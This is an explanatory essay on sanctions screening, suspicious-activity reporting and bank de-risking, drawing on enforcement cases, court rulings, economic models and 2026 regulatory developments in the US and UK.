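In many of the violations covered by Bank of America's sanctions settlement of 13 October 2026, the software found the match and somebody dismissed it, so better software would not have prevented them. MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures* reports the settlement as separate from the bank's much larger money-laundering penalties. Mr. Sanctions' *Bank of America, N.A. Settles with OFAC for $11,662,930* (2026), a specialist blog's summary, counts 475 apparent violations worth $14.8 million.

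Most of them involved blocked banks, mainly Russian ones, that remained in a directory the bank used to route international payments. Between February 2022 and March 2025, it sent 403 payments to or through 35 such banks. In some cases it had not yet updated its filter after a new listing. In others, analysts wrongly marked a true match as a false positive. The bank also had a rule that automatically suppressed an alert if it matched one that an analyst had cleared, so a single mistake could let later payments through without review.

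A separate design fault gave low or medium priority to customers whose name and date of birth exactly matched a listed person's. As a result, three listed people made 31 transactions through their accounts. The bank took six months to fix the fault after finding it. In 2023 the bank moved its customers to a new screening system, which produced more alerts than the staff could handle, and a listed person's business kept its account for 14 months. The business moved only $340 in that time, but the bank was liable for those payments too.

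Lowering the match score required for an alert finds more listed names in theory, but the extra alerts can make the true ones harder to find and lead analysts to expect that the next alert is false. A bank that wants to catch more listed customers may therefore need to rank its alerts better, or have more people read them, before it lowers the required score.

OFAC treated the case as not egregious, even though the bank had known since March 2022 that it was using blocked banks. OFAC did not reduce the penalty for the bank's fixes or cooperation, because the bank had investigated too narrowly and answered OFAC's questions slowly and in pieces. The bank had voluntarily disclosed only 62 of the 475 violations. In an earlier settlement, OFAC had also criticised Bank of America for taking more than two years to act on a known defect in its filter.

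### Refusing people who are on no list

A company can avoid much of this trouble by turning away anyone who might be a match. This happened to Sergio Ramirez, the plaintiff in the American case *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), when he tried to buy a car in California in 2011. His TransUnion credit report warned that his name matched names on OFAC's list, so the dealer refused to sell to him and his wife bought the car instead. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. His date of birth would have quickly settled the matter, but the dealer had little reason to check it.

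Banks can also block a payment because of its wording. Comsure's *Financial crime* (2026) reproduces a *Guardian* extract in which Oliver Bullough describes a Somali community leader in Birmingham whose bank blocked transfers if she wrote the payment reference in Somali. It isn't clear from her story which control blocked them. It may have been a fraud or terrorist-financing check instead of a sanctions filter, but the effect on the customer is the same.

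*XTX Markets Technologies v Mazars*, which a London county court decided in October 2025, concerned a refusal based on nationality. XTX, a London trading firm, had asked the accountants Mazars to run its payroll in several countries. Its owner, Alexander Gerko, held British and Russian citizenship and had never been on the UK's sanctions list. After the invasion of Ukraine, Mazars replied that it was not accepting new clients with Russian owners. Mazars said on its website that the policy covered only people and companies under sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *XTX Loses Case With Mazars Over Billionaire Russian Owner* (2025).

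XTX lost because, by the time Mazars refused, XTX was seeking services only in France and the United States, which the UK's Equality Act did not cover. But the judge said that if Mazars had refused work in the UK, she would have found direct discrimination on grounds of nationality and rejected both of Mazars's defences (Malhotra, 2025, *County Court Rejects Discrimination Claim On Procedural Grounds*).

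Mazars argued that the refusal was reasonably necessary to comply with sanctions, because XTX's ownership ran through a chain of Cayman Islands companies and was hard to verify. The judge accepted that this could justify caution. But Mazars had given Gerko's nationality as its reason, and if it was worried about the Cayman companies, it should have explained the problem and asked for more information. If XTX had then refused to cooperate, the defence might have had some force.

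The firm also relied on section 44 of the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018, which protects people from civil claims over things they do in the reasonable belief that they are complying with sanctions. The decision-makers gave no evidence of what they had believed. Lester (2025), in *UK court judgment in Equality Act sanctions discrimination case*, reads the ruling to mean that Mazars would have been liable if it had refused services in the UK.

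These remarks do not bind other courts, because they were not needed to decide the case. Gerko has said he will challenge the result, according to Oninvest. He has had more success in Ireland, where the High Court held in November 2025 that a company can in principle bring such a discrimination complaint, according to L&E Global's *Corporate Entities Entitled to Pursue Discrimination Complaints Under Equality Legislation*. The ruling allowed XTX to pursue its complaint against an Irish investment fund that had allegedly turned it away over sanctions concerns. Few ordinary customers could afford to litigate in two countries over a refusal.

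### When strict liability is worth its cost

Strict liability makes most sense when a company can look up the answer. Sanctions lists are public, a check costs little, and money that reaches a weapons buyer is hard to get back. If OFAC had to prove knowledge, Apple's poor screening software would have been a complete defence. Strict liability also means regulators don't have to reconstruct what each employee in a large organisation knew.

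These arguments are weaker when a company is not on the list itself but belongs to someone who is. Anyone could read that New Opportunities was under sanctions, but finding out that it owned Okko took research, and Russia was removing information from its company registers at the time. A company can do that research well and still get the wrong answer. Refusing all Russian developers would have been safer for Apple, but it would have shut out developers with no connection to anyone on a list.

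Suppose a bank's customer shares a name with a listed person, there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that he is that person, and a violation would cost the bank $400,000 in penalties and legal fees. Serving him without a check would cost the bank $200 on average, which is more than the $100 a year his account brings in, so the bank would do better to refuse him. But if it can rule out the match by spending $10 to check his date of birth, it does better to check and keep him. If the doubt concerns a chain of offshore companies and takes $3,000 of a lawyer's time to resolve, only a valuable customer is worth the expense.

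The risk of a British fine is small. OFSI's *Financial sanctions enforcement* lists 15 monetary penalties between January 2019 and March 2026. Standard Chartered was fined £20.5 million, but no other penalty was above £465,000. This makes a blanket refusal harder to justify, though firms may also fear prosecution, bad publicity and much larger American penalties. The discounts for care and disclosure help less than they might, because a firm learns how a regulator will treat its mistake only after making it.

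Parliament could have chosen a rule between the old British test and the new one, making companies liable for a breach unless they could show they had taken reasonable care. Apple's subsidiary might well have been fined under that rule too, since it had not asked Russian developers who their owners were. But a company that had asked, checked the answer and been deceived would have had a defence, and so less reason to refuse Russian customers without asking.

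## What millions of suspicion reports produce

A bank analyst can usually find out whether a match against a sanctions list was right, but often never learns whether a reported suspicion was, because the state rarely tells the bank what became of the report. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the United States in the year to September 2025, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million a year three years earlier. Businesses also filed 21.5 million currency reports, which don't require any suspicion.

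The British total has been flatter. The UK received 866,616 reports in the year to March 2025, slightly fewer than the year before and below the record of about 901,000 in 2021-22, according to The Paypers. Banks sent about 85% of them, according to IPA. Relative to population, the two countries' totals are similar, at roughly one report a year for every 70 people in the United States and every 80 in the UK.

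### How investigators use the reports

For *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions about their work in 2017. They reported reviewing about 16 million alerts and filing more than 640,000 SARs. Among those that kept track, a median of 4% of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement, a figure critics often quote.

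That 4% measures how often investigators contacted the bank, not how often they used a report. Suppose the baker's bank reports her $80,000 wire, and two years later a detective looking into the foreign sender searches FinCEN's database for its name. The detective finds the date, the baker's account and the onward transfer, and needs nothing more. The bank would count that report among the 96% with no follow-up. In the UK, the National Crime Agency does not routinely update businesses on their reports, and a business may learn of an investigation only if the police ask for more information.

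Analysts also use reports in bulk. FinCEN examined 67,540 reports linked to suspected human smuggling between 2023 and 2025 to see who was sending money and from where. Any single report may have mattered little, and nobody had reason to call the business that filed it.

*From Suspicion to Action* (2017), by the EU's police agency, Europol, came closer to measuring how often reports are used. Using figures from the EU's financial intelligence units (FIUs), it found that authorities investigated only about 10% of reports further, a share that had not changed since 2006. But countries differ in what they count as a report, and the UK and the Netherlands produced about two-thirds of the EU's total. Dutch businesses report "unusual" transactions, which the Dutch FIU then sifts for suspicious ones, so it will always discard most of what it receives.

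The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies. In a 2020 report, it estimated that 72% of investigators and other staff there had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in their work between 2015 and 2018. This figure counts people, so an investigator who used one report in four years counts as much as one who searches them daily. The GAO's 72% and the banks' 4% can therefore both be right. In 2022 the GAO called for better Justice Department statistics on how agencies use the reports.

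According to FinCEN's yearly review, the criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, searched the data in 94% of its cases in 2025. In 88.6% of the cases it opened, the main suspect appeared in at least one filing, such as a SAR or a currency report. But only 11.7% of its investigations began with a filing, and about nine in ten of those filings were SARs, so about one investigation in ten began with a SAR. The unit's chief, Guy Ficco, nonetheless describes the data as often the first sign of trouble, according to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*.

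SARs or currency reports were linked to 38.8% of the FBI's active investigations into complex financial crime, but only 15.1% of those into international terrorism. FBI suspects in the five programmes that FinCEN lists appeared in about 20,000 SARs during the year, about 0.4% of those filed. Other agencies use other reports, so the total share in use must be higher. But a suspect's name in a report doesn't prove that the report helped, since a drug dealer who runs a cash business, for example, will appear in currency reports whether or not anybody reads them.

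FinCEN also surveyed people who search its database, and 90% of about 1,400 respondents said the data helped them find new leads. FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness. Investigators who like the database were probably more likely to respond.

These figures suggest that investigators use the reports more as a database to search than as tips to follow up. Useless reports do less harm in a database, because a detective who searches for one name can ignore reports about other people, while an officer who reads new reports to discover crimes has to read the useless ones too.

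### Why most alerts are wrong

Most of the false alarms occur because criminal payments are rare, which is also why a single red flag is weak evidence. Even good software can't avoid this problem. Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments, of which 1,000 are criminal. Its monitoring software catches 90% of the criminal payments and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

The software flags 900 criminal payments and 1% of the 9,999,000 lawful ones, or 99,990. That makes 100,890 alerts, and only about one in 112 involves a crime, although the software classifies about 99% of all payments correctly.

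Catching more criminals would barely raise the share of correct alerts. If the software found all 1,000, the share would rise only to 1%. If it instead wrongly flagged only one lawful payment in a thousand, the share would rise to about 8%, because lawful payments far outnumber criminal ones.

Human review raises the share of correct reports much more. Suppose analysts dismiss 95% of the false alerts and pass on 80% of the true ones. They would then send the state about 5,000 reports on lawful payments and 720 on criminal ones, so 12.6% of the reports would be correct. The Bank Policy Institute's members filed about one report for every 25 alerts, so a cut of this size is realistic.

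Reviewing the alerts at half an hour each takes the bank about 50,000 hours, or 28 full-time analysts. The analysts also dismiss 180 criminal payments that the software had flagged, more than the 100 it missed. Even after review, seven out of eight reports concern somebody who did nothing wrong.

### Takáts's model of crying wolf

Banks do not have to report every alert, but heavy penalties for failing to report can push them into defensive reporting. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, by Előd Takáts, then an economist at the International Monetary Fund, analyses this problem. It appeared as a working paper in 2007 and in a journal in 2011.

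In his model, a bank can monitor its payments, which costs money and gives it an imperfect idea of which ones are criminal. It then decides which to report. The state has too few investigators to examine every payment, so it uses the reports to choose which ones to investigate. If it later discovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. The bank faces no comparable penalty for reporting an innocent customer.

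The bank therefore compares the cost of a report with the fine it might avoid. If *p* is the chance that a payment is criminal, *q* the chance that the state would discover an unreported crime, *F* the fine and *c* the cost of a report, the bank gains by reporting whenever *p* × *q* × *F* is greater than *c*. Raising the fine gives the bank a reason to report payments that are less likely to be criminal.

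The invented bank above shows how far this can go. Suppose a report costs $50 to write and the state discovers 10% of unreported laundering:

| Fine per missed payment | Reporting pays if the chance of crime exceeds | What the bank reports | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 in 20 | The 5,720 payments its analysts find suspicious | 12.6% |
| $1 million | 1 in 2,000 | All 100,890 alerts | 0.9% |
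| $100 million | 1 in 200,000 | All 10 million payments | 0.01% |

If the fine is $1 million, the bank reports even the alerts its analysts dismissed, because about one in 530 of those is criminal. If it is $100 million, the bank also reports payments that never raised an alert, because one in 99,000 of those is criminal. The state then has a report on every crime, but it knows no more about where to look than if the bank had reported nothing. The bank also has no reason to keep monitoring payments, because its analysts' opinions no longer affect what it reports.

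Takáts recommends smaller fines where fines have become excessive, but a fine that is too small removes the bank's reason to monitor. At $10,000 per fine, the 720 useful reports save the bank an expected $720,000. If reviewing the alerts costs $30 each, or about $3 million in total, the bank would save money by dismissing its analysts and paying the fines.

His other remedy is to charge the bank a fee for each report. Suppose the fine stays at $1 million but every report costs the bank an extra $1,000. Reporting then saves the bank money only when the chance of crime is above about 1 in 95. The bank would stop sending in raw alerts, where the chance is 1 in 112, but would still report the payments its analysts find suspicious, where the chance is about 1 in 8. It would still have reason to review alerts, because review and reporting together would cost around $9 million and save an expected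 $72 million in fines.

Takáts found some support for the model in American data from around the turn of the century, when fines and reports rose while money-laundering prosecutions fell, as it predicts. This evidence is weak because prosecutors may have had other priorities, especially after September 2001.

The model also doesn't fully fit American penalties. FinCEN fined TD Bank and Bank of America for failures across whole programmes, and a bank that misses one launderer despite sound controls faces much less danger than the model assumes. An analyst whose files an examiner may reread could still behave as Takáts describes. Fees have a separate problem, because a report that looks worthless to one bank may match three others which that bank can't see. A charge of $1,000 would discourage those reports along with the useless ones.

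### The dispute over effectiveness

Ronald Pol, a New Zealand researcher, made the best-known case against the whole system in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020). He compared the roughly $3 billion in criminal money that authorities confiscate worldwide each year with the roughly $3 trillion that crime generates, a recovery rate of about 0.1%. Compliance costs businesses about $300 billion, a hundred times what the authorities recover.

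These figures are rough, because nobody can count the proceeds of crime directly and estimates of compliance costs rest largely on surveys of the industry that pays them. But Pol's conclusion does not depend on precise figures, since criminals would still keep 99% of their money if the true recovery rate were ten times higher.

The British figures look better because they measure something narrower. UK government analysis found that suspicion reports helped deny criminals £230.4 million in the year to March 2023, or 36% of all the assets that authorities denied them that year. Reports therefore contribute heavily to what the state recovers, but the state may still recover little. The £230.4 million is also less than the £272.6 million that UKFIU credits to consent requests alone in the same year, so the two analyses must count differently.

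Defenders of the system reply that confiscation is the wrong measure. If a fraudster goes to prison because of a bank's report but has already spent the money, his conviction adds nothing to Pol's $3 billion. According to FinCEN's review, 2,795 people whom the FBI had investigated and tied to Bank Secrecy Act reports were convicted in 2025. Some would have been convicted without the reports, and neither FinCEN nor the FBI estimates how many.

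The argument from deterrence is harder to test, because it concerns crimes that did not happen. Controls should deter some crimes by making laundering slower and more expensive. Da Ying Sze concentrated his laundering at TD Bank, which one of its own managers called an "easy target". This is a little evidence that controls elsewhere put launderers off, but also that some of them simply moved to a weaker bank. A record of what professional launderers charge would help to settle the matter, since their prices should rise if controls work.

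Pol's figures are therefore good evidence against the claim that the system takes most of the profit out of crime. They are a much weaker argument for abolishing it, because they don't show how much laundering there would be if banks stopped looking for it. They also compare total costs with total recoveries, while the practical choice is usually about the last million reports, which could be nearly worthless even if the first million were valuable.

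### FATF's 2026 evaluation of the United States

Assessors for FATF (2026) visited the United States in March 2026 to judge how well its anti-money-laundering measures worked. FATF published their report on 1 December. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports that the assessors called the system "mature and highly capable" and rated it high or substantial on nine of eleven outcomes. They listed financial intelligence among its strengths, along with law enforcement, asset recovery and sanctions.

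They gave the lowest rating to the other two, the transparency of company ownership and the supervision of businesses outside finance. FATF had also rated ownership transparency low in its *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016). American lawyers, accountants and estate agents still have no comprehensive anti-money-laundering duties, so an estate agent in Ellen Campbell's position can be prosecuted for laundering without ever having had a bank's broad duties.

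The ownership gap makes suspicion reports less useful. A bank may report that a shell company received $2 million, but an investigator still has to find out who owns it. The federal ownership register was meant to cover 32 million companies. After the government exempted domestic ones, FATF's assessors estimated that it would receive reports from 11,667 foreign companies a year. The assessors accepted that investigators can identify owners in complex cases, but found that they can't do so systematically because the information is scattered and slow to obtain.

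FATF placed the United States in enhanced follow-up, the stricter of its two monitoring tracks, with three years to complete a list of improvements. Enhanced follow-up is separate from FATF's "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. The Treasury announced in November that FATF had recognised the US system's effectiveness, while *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026) stressed the system's failings.

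The evaluation does not refute Pol, because FATF's ratings are expert judgements about whether a country has a working system, based on interviews, statistics and examples of successful cases. A country can earn a high rating for using financial intelligence while criminals keep nearly all their money. The evaluation is better evidence for the narrower claims that American investigators use what banks send them and that the worst gaps are in information banks are poorly placed to supply.

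### The April 2026 proposal

American regulators have accepted part of the case against filing so many reports. FinCEN (2026) notes in its summary of the rule it proposed in April that existing rules set no standard for an effective compliance programme. It also concedes in the proposal that a programme can be effective without preventing every minor misuse.

The proposal's central distinction is between a programme's design and its daily operation. A bank would have to base its controls on an assessment of its own risks, keep the other pillars in place, and carry out the programme "in all material respects". Once a bank had a sound design, regulators could take major action over its daily operation only for significant or systemic failures. The proposal sets no such limit on action over a bad design.

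This would do little to help TD Bank, because a system that leaves 92% of transaction volume unmonitored is badly designed. Bank of America failed for years to pass suspicious activity to its investigators, which would probably count as a systemic failure. But a bank that filed its report on the baker ten days late, and otherwise ran its programme properly, should face no serious consequences. FinCEN also tries to rule out programmes that exist only on paper. A programme fails on design if the bank's own testing shows that a new type of customer is high-risk and the bank keeps treating it as low-risk.

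The proposal would also give FinCEN more influence over bank examiners. Banking regulators would have to give FinCEN at least 30 days' notice, and consider its views, before taking a significant supervisory action under the powers it delegates to them. This could help, because FinCEN knows more than examiners do about which reports investigators search for.

In Takáts's terms, FinCEN would lower the expected penalty for an isolated miss while keeping a large one for banks that don't look. It proposes no fee, so an extra report would still cost a bank almost nothing. How much defensive reporting declined would depend on whether banks trusted examiners to ignore small mistakes.

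The proposal's standard for an "effective" programme is also weaker than the word suggests. A programme would qualify if the bank designed it properly and carried it out, even if none of its reports ever helped an investigator. In 2020 FinCEN considered a definition that included providing highly useful information to the authorities. That would have come closer to measuring results, but it would have been unfair to banks that seldom hear which of their reports were useful. A serious test of results would require the state to give banks that information.

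FinCEN took comments on the proposed rule until 9 June 2026. The rule was not final by 26 October, when Morrison Foerster still described it as a proposal. According to Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Reform of AML/CFT Regulations with Bank Regulators Making Coordinated Proposals*, the rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues the final version, which would give banks time to prepare.

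## Somali money transfers and the dropping of whole customer groups

A bank that fears missing a criminal can file more reports, or it can de-risk, which means ending or refusing business with a whole category of customers instead of assessing each one. Colchester (2014) reported that Barclays said in May 2013 it would close the accounts of Dahabshiil, which specialised in sending money to Somalia, and of some 250 other money-transfer firms.

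Civil war had left Somalia without a functioning banking industry, so Somalis abroad sent money home through transfer shops. Suppose a cleaner in London hands £60 in cash to an agent of the transfer company Dahabshiil. The company pays her mother in Hargeisa, and later pools the cleaner's money with that of many other customers and sends it abroad in one large transfer. Dahabshiil needs a British bank to take in the cash and make that transfer. The bank sees only the total, so it has to trust Dahabshiil to check the cleaner and her mother.

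Barclays had reviewed its business with money-transfer firms in late 2012 and early 2013, according to Mondaq (2014). O'Regan (2013), in *United Kingdom*, explains that the bank wanted less exposure to the sector because of the risk of money laundering and terrorist financing, but had no specific concerns about the firms that later sued. In a reply to a public petition, quoted in FinTech Futures' *Barclays loses High Court battle on remittance closures*, Barclays cited a regulator's report suggesting that some money-transfer firms had been complicit in financing terrorism. It added that regulators had fined global banks hundreds of millions of dollars for failing to stop financial crime. The report gave Barclays reason to examine Dahabshiil closely but was not evidence against the firm.

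### What Somali families stood to lose

For *Family Ties* (2013), Hammond surveyed 718 households in Somaliland and Puntland, in northern Somalia, in the summer of 2012. In her main sample, 41% received money from abroad, including 28% of rural households. Most recipients depended on a single relative and spent the money mainly on food, rent, school fees and medicine. About a third said they could not afford basic food, medicines and school fees if the transfers stopped. Recipients also passed on roughly 14% of the money to other relatives, so a closed account in London could affect households with nobody abroad.

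Dahabshiil's staff helped with the study, and the researchers could not work in southern and central Somalia because it was too dangerous. People may also misjudge how they would cope with a loss that hasn't happened. But other figures also suggest that the transfers matter a great deal. Hammond put them at at least $1.2 billion a year, compared with average annual aid of $834 million. By 2023 they had reached $1.7 billion, more than the Somali government's budget, according to allAfrica's *Somalia*.

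### The injunction against Barclays

Dahabshiil found one possible replacement for Barclays, but a spokeswoman told the journalist Rachel Louise that this provider could not process cash, which made up the vast majority of Dahabshiil's business. Dahabshiil asked the High Court to stop the closure under competition law, which forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. It submitted evidence that Barclays had about 70% of the British market for banking money-transfer firms, and Barclays offered no figures in reply.

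On 5 November 2013 Mr Justice Henderson ordered Barclays to keep serving Dahabshiil until a trial, according to Brick Court Chambers' *International money remitter wins interim injunction against Barclays* (2013). He did not yet have to decide whether Barclays had broken the law. He found a serious question about whether Barclays was dominant in the market, and left for trial its defence that the sector's risks justified its withdrawal. He then compared the harm on each side. Without an account, the money transfer firms would have to stop trading, and damages paid years later could not repair that. The law firm Bristows points out that Barclays would probably lose nothing by waiting.

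Barclays failed to get permission to appeal, according to City A.M.'s *Somali transfer firm wins right to keep banking with Barclays*. But it got most of what it wanted in an April 2014 settlement, agreeing to keep the account open only while Dahabshiil moved elsewhere. The case never reached trial, so the court did not rule on whether a dominant bank may drop a blameless customer because of its sector.

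The legal argument also worked only because Barclays had so much of the market. According to Arnold, Barclays was by then the last major bank serving firms that operated in Somalia. Customers dropped earlier by a bank that still had several competitors could not have used the same argument, because that bank would not have been dominant.

### Why closing the account pays

A hypothetical example shows why a bank might drop a customer it believes to be honest. Suppose a small money-transfer firm brings its bank $1,500 a year in fees, and checking the firm's payments costs the bank $1,000. Each year there is also a 1 in 5,000 chance that the firm turns out to have helped a criminal and the bank pays a $10 million penalty, which costs the bank an average of $2,000 a year. The bank therefore loses an average of $1,500 a year by keeping the account, so it closes it.

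Almost all such customers are innocent. Even if ten firms were guilty for every one that led to a penalty, 499 out of 500 would have done nothing wrong. But a bank that compares only its own costs and revenue will close all 500 accounts.

The table shows what happens when the authorities, or better technology, change one or two of the numbers.

| Change | Result of keeping the account | Result of closing it | Choice |
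|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$1,500 | $0 | Close |
| Checks become free | −$500 | $0 | Close |
| Penalty capped at $2 million | +$100 | $0 | Keep |
| Checks cost $400 and penalty capped at $5 million | +$100 | $0 | Keep |
| Bank pays $2,000 for each wrongful closure | −$1,500 | −$2,000 | Keep |

Cheaper checks alone would not make this customer profitable, because the expected penalty is larger than the fees. A new system that cost $500 and also cut the chance of a penalty to 1 in 20,000 would leave the bank with a profit of $500. Capping penalties below $2.5 million would make the customer profitable even with the current checks, but to keep banks monitoring, regulators would have to limit the cap to banks that made proper checks and were deceived.

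Charging banks for wrongful closures works only if customers can prove their cases. If one in ten succeeded, the charge would have to exceed $15,000 to change the bank's decision. The charge would also make the bank keep an account that loses money, so the bank might refuse such customers when they first apply. American prosecutors have recently demanded banks' records on closed accounts (Ni, 2026, *DOJ subpoenas banks in widening Trump campaign against debanking*), so closing accounts now carries legal risk.

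The bank's calculation also leaves out other people's losses. If losing the account costs the transfer firm and its customers $4,000 a year, closing it saves the bank $1,500 but causes a net loss of $2,500, unless it also prevents a crime. Dahabshiil's Somali recipients, who used the transfers for food and school fees, had no contract with Barclays, and its accounts did not include their losses.

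### Why banks do more than the rules ask

Fear of penalties is only one reason for excessive caution. De Koker and Casanovas (2024), in *'De-Risking', De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services*, draw on a 2011 study from South Africa, where the law let banks use simpler identity checks for a basic account aimed at people on low incomes. Many banks kept the stricter checks anyway. Researchers interviewed the banks' compliance officers, tested the results in two workshops, and identified 14 reasons for keeping the stricter checks. Many of these reasons had little to do with how risky the customers were.

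Where the law was unclear, compliance officers designed procedures to satisfy every reading a regulator or court might adopt. They also prepared for stricter rules they expected later, to avoid paying for changes twice.

Others came from the way banks work. Relaxing a check could require new forms and expensive changes to computer systems. Senior managers doubted that counter staff could use discretion reliably, so they replaced it with fixed rules stricter than the law. Some banks copied British banks or followed the standards of a foreign parent company. Compliance officers also worried about their careers, and some believed a cautious record would earn them leniency if something went wrong.

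The study covered one product in one country, and South African banks then followed detailed rules instead of today's risk-based approach. De Koker and Casanovas argue that the same pressures remain, which seems likely. The newer approach gives a bank more freedom to judge risk, but also more chances to overestimate it.

Supervisors' conduct also mattered. In October 2014 FATF warned banks against the "wholesale cutting loose of entire classes of customer". But HSBC had paid $1.92 billion to American authorities in 2012, and earlier in 2014 BNP Paribas had agreed to pay nearly $8.9 billion over its dealings with sanctioned countries. De Koker and Casanovas think such penalties outweighed the warnings. Supervisors also seldom examined why a bank had refused a customer or what evidence it had used. In 2023 the US Treasury adopted a strategy against unnecessary de-risking. The strategy did not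 include a right to a bank account, though American officials had considered one.

### How much banking disappeared

The best figures are on correspondent banking, in which a bank in one country provides accounts and payment services for a bank in another. A bank in Barbados, for instance, needs an American correspondent to make most dollar payments. *Heat versus Light* (Nance, Tsingou and Kay, 2021), a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta paper, analyses reports based on messages sent through SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other instructions. The reports cover more than 200 countries and territories from 2011 to 2019.

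The number of active correspondents fell by 22% over that period. The fall was 34% in Latin America and the Caribbean and 14% in North America. On average, Caribbean countries lost their direct links with a third of the countries they had been connected to, and Melanesian countries lost about 40%.

Payments grew all the same. Their number rose by about 45% worldwide and their value by about 22%, so much of the business evidently moved to the links that remained. Small island states lost more links than other places, but the value of their payments still rose by about 25%. The averages conceal large differences, as these offshore financial centres show:

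| Place | Change in correspondent links, 2011–2019 | Change in value of payments |
|---|---|---|
| Vanuatu | −58% | +65% |
| Mauritius | −42% | +30% |
| Bahamas | −35% | −33% |
| Cyprus | −34% | −82% |
| Barbados | −33% | −30% |

The number of correspondent banking links a country loses is a poor measure of harm. Vanuatu lost more than half of its links but sent or received more money than before. Total value is also an imperfect measure, because a few large companies can account for most of it. If a hundred families lose their transfers and one hotel chain doubles its payments, the total can still rise. A country with two correspondents left is also in more danger of being cut off than one with ten, even if its payments are growing.

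Nance and colleagues are similarly cautious about claims that de-risking made it more expensive to send money home. The average cost of sending $200 fell from about 9.5% in 2009 to 7.2% at the end of 2017. In Latin America and the Caribbean, where banks had cut the most links, it rose from 5.9% to 6.2% between 2018 and 2019 but stayed below the world average. Nobody can observe what prices would have been if the banks had stayed, and cheaper digital services were spreading at the same time. Somalia may have fared worse. Oxfam's *New assessment confirms major drop in remittances to Somalia* attributes part of a significant fall in remittances to problems with the money-transfer system.

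The evidence of trouble with banks is better for charities, because researchers asked them directly. In 2016 the Charity & Security Network, an advocacy group, oversaw a nationally representative survey of American nonprofits. According to Nance and colleagues, two-thirds of those with international accounts had faced obstacles, though only 15% faced them regularly. About 37% reported delayed transfers and 33% reported higher fees. Small charities had more trouble than large ones, and peacebuilding groups were the most likely to lose their accounts.

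Charities named Europe as the destination of delayed transfers about twice as often as the Middle East and North Africa, which is hard to explain by fear of terrorism. They may have sent more money to Europe, however, and the figures count mentions rather than the share of transfers that were delayed. Most respondents (69%) thought the problem was neither growing nor shrinking.

### Who is to blame

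Large banks blame the anti-money-laundering rules for de-risking. FATF said in 2014 that it was a misconception to blame the rules alone, because banks also worried about profits, capital requirements, their reputations and the aftermath of the financial crisis. In 2015 the World Bank surveyed 24 large international banks, the banking authorities of 110 jurisdictions, and 170 local and regional banks, a group that was losing its correspondent banks. Concern about money laundering and terrorist financing was a cause according to 95% of the large banks, 48% of the authorities and 19% of the smaller banks. The authorities most often named a lack of profit.

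In their answers, large banks had reason to blame regulators rather than admit that they didn't think poor countries were worth serving, and regulators had reason to blame the banks' pursuit of profit. The smaller banks had less to gain from either explanation, but they could only guess at their correspondent banks' reasons.

Nance and colleagues tested the banks' account against other evidence. Correspondent links were already declining in 2011, before the record fines of 2012 and 2014. The International Monetary Fund calculated that fines for failures to stop money laundering and terrorist financing made up only 16% of what misconduct had cost banks. The largest penalties also followed years of serious violations, not isolated mistakes. HSBC had understaffed its compliance department and failed to review transactions that its systems flagged. Its profits rose the year after the fine. The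 paper concludes that governments trying to reduce de-risking should not focus mainly on anti-money-laundering rules.

This is good evidence against the claim that a few huge fines caused the whole decline, but weaker evidence against blaming the rules more broadly. The figures start in 2011, a decade after governments began tightening the rules in response to terrorism, so they can't show what happened to correspondent links during that decade. The paper also separates money-laundering fines from sanctions fines, which were often larger, although a banker worried about a payment to Somalia has reason to fear both.

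Profit and regulation are hard to separate. The invented transfer firm is unprofitable because of checks and expected penalties, and without them it would bring in $1,500 a year. Its banker could truthfully say that regulation caused the closure, and the regulator could just as truthfully say that the bank closed an unprofitable account. De Koker and Casanovas make the same point about FATF's list, since compliance costs reduce profits and a bank's reputation suffers most when criminals use the bank.

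Thomas Curry, who ran the OCC during those years, said in a 2018 interview with Nance that the prospect of criminal prosecution had been "a major motivation for banks". His view carries some weight because regulators usually play down their own part. Charities had a more specific grievance, because FATF had called nonprofits "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists in 2001, with little evidence, and dropped that wording only in 2016. In 2018 a compliance official at a large international bank complained that American examiners were still asking for lists of the nonprofits it served, which he took as a sign that they considered all nonprofits dangerous.

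The rules probably do much of their damage through such signals and the cost of checks, mostly to customers who bring in little money. A bank will pay for the same checks on an oil company. That would explain why both sides can find evidence for their accounts, and why changing the rules would help small transfer firms more than it would help countries whose business had become unprofitable for other reasons.

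### The American closures of 2026

Banks may now be dropping immigrants in the United States in a similar way. Berry (2026) reported in June, in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown*, that more than 20,000 consumers had abruptly lost their bank accounts in recent months, and that experts believed banks were responding to the Trump administration's immigration policies.

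No rule required the banks to do this. President Trump's executive order of 19 May 2026 directed regulators to act but changed nothing immediately, according to *Federal Attack on Immigrant Banking and Credit*, by the National Consumer Law Center, which campaigns for low-income consumers. On 5 June, FinCEN and three other agencies issued an advisory with red flags for illegal employment. One concerns customers who open accounts with an individual taxpayer identification number (ITIN), which the government gives to people who must file tax returns but cannot get a Social Security number. The agencies suggested that an ITIN may justify closer checks, but warned that no single red flag is conclusive. The advisory is not binding.

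Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told bankers that the advisory "does not ask banks to become immigration officers" (ABC News, *Treasury expands bank data-sharing rules tied to Trump immigration crackdown*, 2026). Trump had warned more bluntly that accounts used to enable illegal immigration "will be shut down" (Latin Times, *Trump Moves to Restrict Financial Access for Undocumented Migrants*, 2026). In July, regulators added guidance warning that borrowers who might be deported could fail to repay their loans. Hussein and Sweet (2026), in *Regulators issue new guidance on bank lending risk tied to borrowers*, describe the whole series of measures as designed to encourage banks to drop such customers without ordering them to.

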